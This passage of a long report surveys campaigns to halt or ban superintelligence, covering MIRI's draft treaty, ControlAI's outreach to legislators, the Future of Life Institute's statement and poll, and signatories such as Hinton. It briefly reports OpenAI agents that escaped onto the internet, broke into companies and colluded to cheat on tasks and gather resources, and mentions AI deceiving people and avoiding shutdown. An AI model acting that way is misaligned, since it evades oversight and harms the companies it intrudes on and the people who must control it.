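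By their own figures, much depends on these extra measures. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, which they are not sure anyone could find, would pass the 10²⁴ limit in twelve days and could do about thirty times that much computation in a year. With 2025 methods, this would probably produce nothing more dangerous than existing models. A secret project would need better methods to get further, which is another reason for the ban on research. If the ban failed to stop that research, hidden clusters of this size would become a serious threat.

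A country could also openly defy the treaty, and it could move quickly because the treaty would leave most AI chips in use. If the chips and the chip factories were destroyed, that country would need perhaps a decade or more to reach superintelligence. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they believe monitoring can work.

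Other treaty members would respond to a violation with diplomacy, then sanctions, and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage or force. They would not have to prove what the violator intended, because the treaty would treat any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Gathering the chips into known places would also make them easier to disable.

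The drafters write that it is hard to predict how well the safeguards would work, and that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Suspicion could create that dilemma even if nobody was cheating.

The draft also depends on an assumption that is quickly becoming outdated. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously good enough at research to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on training and worry less about inference. If a model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors also have to check what people are using it for, which is harder and more intrusive. The team said its proposal would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but that delay could change this.

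### When the halt would end

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and agreed on which methods work. Lifting them would also require strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop advanced AI. Governments might add other conditions, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power.

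The halt could last decades. The drafters say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Experts disagree about how hard alignment is, so the drafters want a treaty that can last a long time, even if leaders later decide to end it early. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since regulators already impose strict controls on far smaller risks in industries such as nuclear power.

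### Four futures and the off switch

In its May 2025 research agenda, MIRI compared a halt with three other ways the world might handle advanced AI and rated the risks of each. In a US national project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development everywhere. Under a light-touch approach, companies carry on much as they do now. In the last, countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

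| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are the team's own judgements of what each world would be like, and they don't account for how likely anyone is to bring it about. A halt does best in the table largely because the difficulty of achieving one is listed separately, among the drawbacks. There the team also concedes that a halt is "not a complete strategy", since people would still have to decide what to do with the time.

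The team rated every risk of a halt as low except lock-in, in which a bad arrangement of power becomes permanent. A government that tracks chips and questions researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it gives people who think superintelligence is far off or impossible no reason to accept the new surveillance.

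In the agenda, the team also argues for MIRI's fallback demand, the off switch. The team thinks nobody should object to having the ability to stop AI development, even if they oppose using it, and that the monitoring, laws and institutions it requires would also help against terrorism and international instability. Scher and colleagues take a similar approach to the treaty, proposing to introduce it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

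MIRI still wants a halt. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, an employee wrote that MIRI does not ask for a halt in the hope of getting weaker regulations. Asking for an off switch is compatible with wanting a halt, because a halt would need most of the same machinery. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, which is close to endorsing an off switch. MIRI's newsletter welcomed the statement and urged readers to ask their political representatives for an international halt.

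### The book and the advertising

MIRI's biggest effort to create demand for such a treaty was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published on 16 September 2025. They mean the title literally for a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes losing control of superhuman AI as the default outcome in their argument.

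MIRI had already made much the same case in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay it posted on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. The essay first argues that AI will not stop at the human level. In Go, programs went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. It then argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that these would very probably be the wrong ones. Training sets billions or trillions of numbers inside a modern AI, and nobody knows how to read a goal in those numbers or put one there. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted.

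A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of doing something else if its goals didn't require them to survive. The essay ends by arguing that a sufficiently aggressive policy could still prevent this. Much of the argument depends on the claim that the goals would be wrong. Someone who thinks developers have a fair chance of getting them right will reject the book's conclusion, but could still accept the treaty, because the case for it requires only a 10% risk.

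The book reached seventh place on the New York Times list of print and electronic non-fiction and eighth among hardcovers, according to a commenter on *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post. Another commenter noted its few Amazon reviews and wondered what the ranking meant. A bestseller rank compares a book with others on sale at the same time, so it does not show how many people bought it. MIRI (2025) reported that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned. Reviews were often polarised. The book appealed to people on different political sides, and its endorsers included Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking.

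A year later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed events since publication. They noted that AI agents could now do software tasks that take a person hours, and that Anthropic had ended up with a model, Mythos, that could hack at the level of a nation state. They gave most attention to the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and broke into other companies. By their account, groups of these agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. They also complained that OpenAI had not been fully open about the incident, and that outsiders learned only in August how serious it was.

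These events support the book's claim that developers cannot reliably control what their systems pursue. They are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because people noticed the agents and survived them. Soares remains pessimistic. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (a 401(k) is a retirement account), Gioino (2026) reported in October that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

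MIRI has since tried to reach people who would never read the book. Its staff now publish AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. They hope readers who come for those subjects will become more open to MIRI's views on extinction. They also published an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, asking the US government to lead the way to a global halt. Soares took part in a public debate on AI hosted by the astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by declaring support for a treaty banning superintelligence.

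In November 2026 MIRI and a partner called Don't Panic began an advertising campaign that includes a short film meant for cinemas. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to online without reading. The first of its seven terms is "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control", and news reports of the OpenAI break-in follow it. Another is about safety promises that AI companies have broken.

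The LessWrong user rcc (2026) doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject, complaining in *rcc's Shortform* that it never defines superintelligence or explains why superintelligence would threaten anybody. rcc thought viewers would only have their existing belief that extinction is bad confirmed. Another user replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone. The criticism still matters for MIRI because it wants a specific and very costly treaty, and people who merely dislike AI companies might be satisfied with much less.

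### What donors made of the change

MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, compared with between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. The $7.7 million was in 2020, when its team was largest. Campaigning has therefore cost about as much a year as research did, though MIRI's central forecast for 2026 was $8 million. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve and wanted $16 million, enough for two years.

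To fill the gap, MIRI held its first fundraiser since 2019, with a target of $6 million. It wrote that it did not know how many past funders would also pay for communications and governance work. One employee told prospective donors that MIRI planned to try things unlike anything it had done before, so its record, apart from the book, was a poor guide.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, nearly a third of it on the last day of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, matched the first $1.6 million, bringing the total to $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. MIRI called this the strongest fundraiser in its history.

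Of these donors, 155 had given before, and they provided 62% of the $1.8 million, an average of about $7,200 each. The other 195 were new and gave an average of about $3,500. So a good number of MIRI's old supporters accepted the change and paid for it, while the new work attracted a larger group who gave less. The figures do not show how many former donors stayed away because they had wanted to fund research.

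Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser's original target, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together they gave about seven times as much as the 350 donors had in December. MIRI said that the fundraiser and these two gifts had roughly tripled its reserves and would let it hire with more confidence. Because most of the money came from two rich people, it is weaker evidence that donors in general support the campaign.

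MIRI had also relied on large gifts when research was its main work. Donors gave so much in 2020 and 2021 that it did not need another fundraiser until 2025. In years when cryptocurrency boomed, much of MIRI's support came from people who had invested in it. MIRI thought that low cryptocurrency prices during much of the last quarter of 2025 might have reduced donations. The fundraiser could therefore have missed its target even if nobody objected to the new strategy.

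## Which other safety researchers and organisations turned to campaigning?

Connor Leahy and Andrea Miotti left Conjecture, a London alignment company, for the campaign group ControlAI. The Future of Life Institute funded safety research before it published the March 2023 pause letter. David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, founded the campaign group Evitable. Their demands all differ somewhat from MIRI's, and some of them had feared superintelligence for years before they campaigned against it.

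| | Earlier work | Public call for a stop or ban | What they ask for now | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy and Miotti (ControlAI) | Alignment company | March 2023 (Leahy) | Global prohibition of superintelligence | Legislators |
| Future of Life Institute | Research grants and principles | March 2023 | Prohibition of superintelligence, licensing, a halt to self-improving AI | Governments and the public |
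| Krueger (Evitable) | Academic alignment research | 2025 | Removal of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them | Voters |

### From Conjecture to ControlAI

Leahy first became known for making language models more widely available. In 2019, as a student, he built a partial copy of GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the full model. A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, which set out to replicate GPT-3 and gave its models away. He then co-founded Conjecture, which raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors.

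In December 2022 Leahy debated the risk from AI with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Leahy was more pessimistic because he expected AI to become much more capable quite suddenly and then behave very differently from what its makers wanted. He also thought that training models on human feedback only put a friendly mask on something alien. He signed the pause letter three months later, and by October 2023 he was working with ControlAI to get governments to pause the development of human-level general AI. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he would become ControlAI's US director.

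So he was asking for a pause three years before he left alignment research. He feared AI even earlier, as his founding of an alignment company in 2021 shows. His attitude to spreading powerful models, however, clearly changed. There is good evidence that Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, changed jobs, but none that his views changed.

Some colleagues distrusted Leahy's early work with governments. A group of alignment researchers who reviewed Conjecture in 2023 thought its research was poor and that EleutherAI had made the race between developers worse. They had also heard from unnamed people that Conjecture's outreach was damaging the field's goodwill among policymakers. But they were glad that Leahy was warning the public.

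### How ControlAI recruits legislators

ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians systematically in November 2024. Its staff write to legislators they have never met, ask for a meeting, explain why superintelligence might cause human extinction, and ask them to sign a short statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and act in parliament.

In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Miotti (writing as Andrea, 2026) described much of this as building common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows about the risk, knows that the others know, and so on. A politician who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but that fear lessens once a hundred colleagues have signed a statement about it. When ControlAI started, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from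 AI.

By 5 May 2026, 125 British politicians had signed ControlAI's statement. Of these, 93 sat in the Commons or the Lords, in almost equal numbers, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three employees did the outreach. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza compared it with eight other British campaigns and ranked it among the fastest in recent political history. lgonza declared a conflict of interest, as a member of a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded.

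ControlAI compares less well if only members of the House of Commons are counted. It won the support of about 46 MPs in sixteen months, whereas the People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on the European Union, won the support of 87 in about twelve. But the People's Pledge had an easier start, since polls already showed 61% of the public in favour of a referendum and Boris Johnson signed within ten days.

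ControlAI briefed politicians who did not already support the campaign, and about half of them signed. Those who agreed to a meeting were probably more sympathetic than those who ignored the invitation. ControlAI held just over 160 meetings. At that rate, the meetings would have produced about 80 signatures, so roughly a third of the 125 signatories must have signed some other way, such as by email.

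ControlAI mostly meets legislators outside the government. Between October 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers disclosed at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and their allies, and roughly one with ControlAI. Its staff did brief the Prime Minister's office.

### What the signatories have agreed to

ControlAI wants a global prohibition of superintelligence, but the British politicians who sign its statement ask the government only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. They also accept that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. The Canadian version, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, calls for a ban through an international "trust but verify" agreement. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports more than 30 Canadian supporters.

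A British signatory may therefore want more AI development. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean guardrails, official recognition of superintelligence as a threat, and "serious and significant investment" in British AI.

In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would make developing superintelligence in the UK a crime, restrict work that leads towards it, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. More than 70 members of the two houses, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to pursue a treaty while the UK holds the G20 presidency. Their letter is a better measure of support for a ban than the earlier,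 milder statement. The number who signed it is not far below the 93 at Westminster who had signed the statement by May, although the letter may have attracted different people.

Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament was due to debate it on 13 November. The law firm Pinsent Masons says in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that bills from individual members very rarely become law without the government's support.

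The bill defines superintelligence by what a system could do, covering AI that can seriously damage British security because it can displace or get around the people in authority. MIRI's treaty instead limits computation. The bill's definition seems closer to what people fear, but a developer might not know that a system met it until the system existed. Much would depend on how strictly the government used its powers over earlier work.

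ControlAI also opposes some measures that would slow AI in general. It does not support moratoriums on building data centres, because they do not address the risk of extinction. Such a moratorium in one country would leave companies elsewhere free to build a superintelligence, though it might still delay its development.

ControlAI has been willing to work on smaller measures that address the risk. It helped draft an amendment that Sobel proposed to a cybersecurity bill in March 2026. The amendment, sponsored by eleven other MPs from three parties, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. This power would be similar to MIRI's off switch, but for a single country.

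The two groups also work together. ControlAI helped bring about hearings in the Canadian parliament at which Malo Bourgon of MIRI testified, as did Miotti, Leahy, Krueger and two leaders of the Future of Life Institute. In the United States, where Leahy leads its work, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff. It also tries to reach the public through popular video makers. One resulting video is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

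### The Future of Life Institute asks for more

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, spent its early years funding safety research and trying to get AI researchers to agree on principles. The principles it published in 2017 called for strict safety controls on self-improving AI, but not a ban. In March 2023 it published a letter calling for a six-month pause, and in October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

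While world leaders were discussing AI at the United Nations, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), asked every country in *Statement* to halt the most dangerous work, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. He wanted companies to need one licence to develop a system and another to release it. Executives would face criminal charges if their systems caused significant harm, and countries would close their markets to companies that could not meet basic safety requirements.

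Aguirre's reason, given two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies, was that the companies had "already lost control of their products". In 2023 the institute had appealed first to the laboratories, but Aguirre now wrote that nobody could trust them to regulate themselves, and he addressed his demands to governments. The break-ins are good evidence that self-regulation can't be trusted, since OpenAI had been trying to contain the agents, but they don't show whether a licensing authority could tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

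The package is easier to introduce piece by piece than MIRI's treaty. One country could adopt licensing or criminal liability on its own, and companies that satisfied the regulator could keep building. But a halt to recursive self-improvement would have to cover every country with a leading developer, and that same week Donald Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI.

The institute also tries to build a broader alliance than MIRI does, one that includes parents and religious groups as well as people who fear extinction. On 15 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders spoke at its Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. Eight days later, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that he and Greg Casar, another progressive in Congress, had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Pinsent Masons thought a Sanders bill was unlikely to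 get far while Republicans controlled Congress.

Specialists disagreed about the 2023 letter, but other campaigners work closely with the institute and have welcomed its move towards prohibition. Aguirre has endorsed ControlAI's campaign in turn.

### David Krueger had worried since 2012

Krueger told Canadian MPs that he was already concerned about extinction when he discovered deep learning, the method behind modern AI, through Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures in 2012. He went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, hoping to learn that the experts had good reasons not to worry, but found that almost nobody was thinking about the risk. The subject was taboo, and researchers feared that raising it would harm their careers.

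He stayed in research for more than a decade, including three years at Cambridge. In 2023 he was a research director on the founding team of the British government's AI safety institute, and he also initiated that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. In 2025 he founded Evitable to organise the public against the race to build superintelligence. He had long held his view of the danger, but his demand for a halt and his full-time campaign for it are new.

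His reason is that research has not produced a safe method and won't soon. He told the MPs that safety tests can show that a system is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Developers also know only roughly how to give an AI the goals they want, and he thinks a small error could be fatal in a superintelligence. In August 2026, he said in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* that the field had made "very little progress" in more than ten years. In his view, therefore, no set of rules would make companies safe, even if they all obeyed it.

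MIRI's leaders reached a similar judgement about alignment, but Krueger comes from mainstream machine learning, so his agreement does not depend on MIRI's theories. His judgement is still one researcher's estimate of his field's progress. His evidence that current methods are inadequate is stronger than his evidence that no amount of investment will fix them in the foreseeable future.

In *AI is not inevitable*, the post in which he launched Evitable, he argued that the risk of humans losing control is large and not worth taking if there is any tolerable way to avoid it. He does not claim to know that it would happen. He proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an agreement that governments can verify. Few companies can make such chips, and he thinks the obstacles are political, not technical.

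Krueger wants stricter limits on hardware than MIRI, whose draft treaty would let most chips stay in use under inspection. He says that useful applications, such as those in medicine and translation, are "not necessarily going anywhere", but many of them run on the same chips. He accepts that there may be less disruptive ways to stop superintelligence, and told the MPs that his plan would be worth the disruption if none of them worked.

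Many of the people he talks to call the plan radical or unrealistic. He replies that it is common sense for anyone who believes the risk is real and sees no better alternative.

Evitable wanted to make the 2026 US midterm elections a yes-or-no referendum on continuing to develop frontier AI, according to *Evitable*, a fundraising page on Manifund. That would be hard to achieve, because candidates differ on many other subjects, so a vote for one of them is weak evidence of the voter's view on AI. MIRI also addresses the public, but mainly to win a treaty between governments.

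### An investor's plea

On 18 November 2026 Geoff Ralston, who invests in AI safety companies, published *Stop!*, an essay addressed to everyone building frontier AI. Ralston (2026) asked them to stop work on recursive self-improvement and general superintelligence until there was clear evidence that such systems would be safe. He did not describe any earlier opposition to a halt, so the essay shows his current position but not a change of mind. He remains optimistic about AI in general, and wants developers to concentrate on specialised systems and on spreading existing technology.

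Ralston answered the worry about China by calling for a verifiable international agreement, and added that finishing first is worth little "if the finish line sits on the edge of a cliff". But his request did not depend on such an agreement. Unlike MIRI, he appealed directly to individual researchers, telling them to "just walk away" and saying that each one who did could make a vital difference. A researcher who resigns may slow a project a little, but the company can hire a replacement. One reader doubted the appeal would work, commenting that abstinence "has a very spotty track record", and asked whether regulation could offer a managed way forward instead.

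## Who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and was it a change of mind?

Thirteen months before Ralston's essay, a much larger group asked for something similar. On 22 October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry joined a call to ban superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. They signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has a short preamble and one sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support building it.

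Both conditions have to hold, so building a design that scientists agreed was safe would still be illegal if the public did not want it. The first condition requires agreement that developers will build superintelligence safely, not just that they could, but it does not require proof. The institute did not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, which country's public has to agree, or who decides. In a comment on thezvi's post, a reader asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Few earlier inventors had to win public support before they started, so the second condition in particular would be new.

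In the preamble, the institute defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Its launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), used a looser definition that required outperforming all humans at only "most" of them. The looser definition might already prohibit a system that beat everyone at mathematics, law and programming but had a poor long-term memory, while the stricter one probably would not.

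### How many people signed

The announcement named a few dozen well-known people and "hundreds of others". On the same day, Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories besides the well-known ones. The count had reached 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote about the statement. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter later reported over 50,000, and the organisers announced the next milestone in the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The statement's website at one point showed 71,390, including 5,000 who had signed the same petition through Ekō, a campaign group.

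Anyone could sign online, so these totals are better evidence of the campaign's reach than of expert opinion. The signatories also signed for different reasons. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, talked to many of the first to sign. He thought that Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, was mostly worried about losing control, which Mullen saw as a threat to national security. People such as Bannon objected that workers would end up living on handouts from the government or from AI companies. Many religious leaders were concerned about human dignity.

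### What the poll measured

The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. It reported in its announcement that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported the status quo.

The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. It weighted the answers to match the national population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm paraphrased the possible answers as never developing "superhuman AI", developing it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe, developing it through normal business processes, or developing it as quickly as possible.

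| View of superhuman AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | About 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Normal business processes | About 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |

The 64% is the sum of the first two rows. Adding them is reasonable if the question is whether to build superintelligence now, since both groups would oppose that. But only about a third of respondents held the statement's position, which would allow superintelligence later.

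The 5% is a less reliable measure of support for the status quo. Companies in 2025 were developing AI through normal business processes, so a fair count of people content with that might be 16%. In the announcement, Tegmark claimed that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, which counts everyone outside the 5% as an opponent, including people with no clear view.

Respondents had also just read a description of a technology that most of them had probably thought little about. It listed what superhuman AI could do and added that many researchers expect it to follow expert-level AI quickly, perhaps within weeks. It mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", so it was not one-sided, but opinions formed this way can easily change. Many respondents also agreed with several conflicting policies. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the results, *The U.S. Public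 Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI. Regulating AI like ordinary software was also more popular than the pause, so people seem to have approved of almost anything that sounded like oversight.

People who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among those who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% wanted no superhuman AI, or none until it was confirmed safe, compared with 49% of those who scored badly. However, people scored higher if they knew that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly reflected having heard about AI's dangers.

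### Did the signatories change their minds?

Comparing the three public statements gives a first answer.

| | March 2023: six-month pause | May 2023: extinction is a priority | October 2025: prohibit superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
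| Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

Hinton looks most like a convert. In May 2023, just after announcing his resignation from Google, he said that a pause was "utterly unrealistic" and that if the United States stopped, "China wouldn't" (Fortune, 2023). He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety. MIT Sloan reported that he told an audience that spring that stopping might be rational, but that he thought it naive to expect it. Later in May, his name was at the top of the extinction statement (Fortune, 2023).

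He explained this more fully in IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*. He said there was too much money in going fast, and he thought profit had won at OpenAI even though the situation there was slanted entirely towards safety. He also said slowing AI down was "not the main point", because he cared more about working out how to make it benevolent.

None of this commits Hinton to opposing a ban on superintelligence. He had argued that a general slowdown would not happen and would not solve the main problem, but not that it would do harm. The 2025 statement would also allow the development he wanted to continue. The launch announcement quoted many signatories on why they had signed, but it did not quote Hinton. Two months later he was again discussing how to make AI benevolent. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) reported his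 proposal to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child.

Hinton went further in 2026. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reported in September that he had joined calls for a slower pace, which he had once dismissed as irrelevant. He said that the risk of losing control was significant and that experts were guessing at the odds. But in an interview on 6 October, summarised in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he repeated that AI will not stop, and he did not think its risks were a reason to refuse to use it. He wanted developers to prove to independent assessors that a frontier model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must, and he thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare.

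A week later Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. The letter, described in The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026), demanded independent oversight but no ban. In November TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* took its title from a remark of his about AI. The remark expresses regret about the past, but he has not gone on to demand a halt. He has barely changed his forecast since 2023 that AI will not stop, though he has changed how much he is willing to ask for despite it.

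Bengio had already called for a pause in March 2023, so if he changed his mind about stopping, he did so before then. In his comment on the 2025 statement, he said that "to safely advance toward superintelligence", researchers must first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and the public must have a much stronger say. He wants both conditions to be met, and does not treat them as a permanent ban.

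Russell, who had also signed the March 2023 call for a stop, described the new statement as milder. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he said, calling it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. His description is hard to reconcile with a text that calls for a prohibition, but it shows what he thought he was signing.

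Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, worked at OpenAI in 2023 and remembered hearing colleagues there say that they needed to sell the public on general AI, or people would get angry and not let them build it. His memory is relevant to the second condition because it suggests that some developers saw public consent as an obstacle to manage. His signature is not evidence of a sudden change of mind. "I think this statement is basically common sense, so I signed it," he wrote, adding that it was not a detailed policy and that much work remained.

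Mowshowitz refused to sign the March 2023 letter but signed the 2025 statement, mainly because they asked for different things. He read the letter as a demand that anyone developing further frontier models get permission first, and the statement as a demand that nobody take a step with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence into existence. Rejecting the first demand is consistent with supporting the second. He did, however, change his opinion of how useful the March letter was.

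Nate Soares signed even though the statement was weaker than he wanted. His institute wants a far more restrictive treaty, and he said he would have written a different statement. According to Mowshowitz, Soares signed to avoid "the narcissism of small differences", or quarrelling with people who agree with him about nearly everything. A reader who saw only the list of names would underestimate what Soares is asking for and might overestimate what Russell is asking for.

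### Laboratory staff and their employers

Few people at the leading companies signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) reports that six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, none of them in the corporate leadership. Particle News named one of the OpenAI signatories, Leo Gao. Nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed. The totals do not show whether any of the fifteen had previously opposed a ban.

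More than 1,200 AI workers signed the request for pacing tools nine months later. Staff evidently find it much easier to support the ability to slow down than a prohibition. thezvi reported that Anthropic publicly backed the later request, which may explain part of the gap, since employees risk less by signing something their employer supports.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement but not the 2025 one. The extinction statement committed them to no policy, so they did not contradict themselves. All three had also refused to sign the March 2023 letter, and Hassabis said that only its signatories would have stopped. Amodei did sign the 2026 request for pacing tools, according to Fortune (2026).

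Elon Musk moved in the opposite direction from Hinton. In March 2023 he signed the call for a six-month pause. He publicly launched xAI a few months later, and he did not sign the 2025 call for a prohibition.

Zhang Peng of the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was the only head of a frontier developer on the institute's list. His signature suggests that at least one leader in China's AI industry would consider a ban, although he cannot speak for the Chinese government or his competitors.

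### Dean Ball's objection

Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that its signatories had avoided the hard part, because any policy to carry it out "would not feel nice to sign". He explained his reasons at length in a debate with Tegmark, published as Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

Ball's first objection was that a law banning superintelligence would have to define it. He imagined a model, perhaps called GPT-7, that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, writes better code and legal arguments than anyone, and speeds up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous, but a legal definition of superintelligence could easily cover it. In practice, he said, the authorities would allow GPT-6 but ban GPT-7 because it sounded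 too frightening.

Ball's second objection was that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating about it. Somebody has to build it, or at least large parts of it, and study it in a confined setting. If the law forbids everyone else from doing so, the group with permission has a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind". Ball argued that this could be dangerous too, and he doubted that countries would cooperate well enough to set it up. He objected to the statement's call to wait until superintelligence was proven safe, and said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply called for never building it.

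Kokotajlo was surprised. He supposed the organisers had added that part as a concession, to make the statement more attractive to people like Ball. Mowshowitz also took it as a concession, and doubted Ball would have kept quiet about a permanent ban.

Scott Alexander defended signing a statement of values without a plan. He argued that once people establish that many of them care about something, they can work out specific policies. He also questioned why a ban would have to take the form Ball described, and why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Another participant pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating a central power.

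Tegmark compared the statement with the campaign against child labour. He argued that people were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and that experts settled the details once there was political will. Ball replied that child labour is far easier to regulate, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about what intelligence is. In the debate, Tegmark said the institute had left the statement vague on purpose. He hoped it would create the political will for people like Ball to draft a good law.

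Alexander's defence works, but if people signed to express a value, campaigners cannot cite their names in support of a particular law. For example, Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast that republished the debate, signed because he opposes a rush to superintelligence. But he dislikes the idea of an AI regulator modelled on drug regulators, and accepts that a ban by one country alone carries competitive risks.

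### From a ban to a licence

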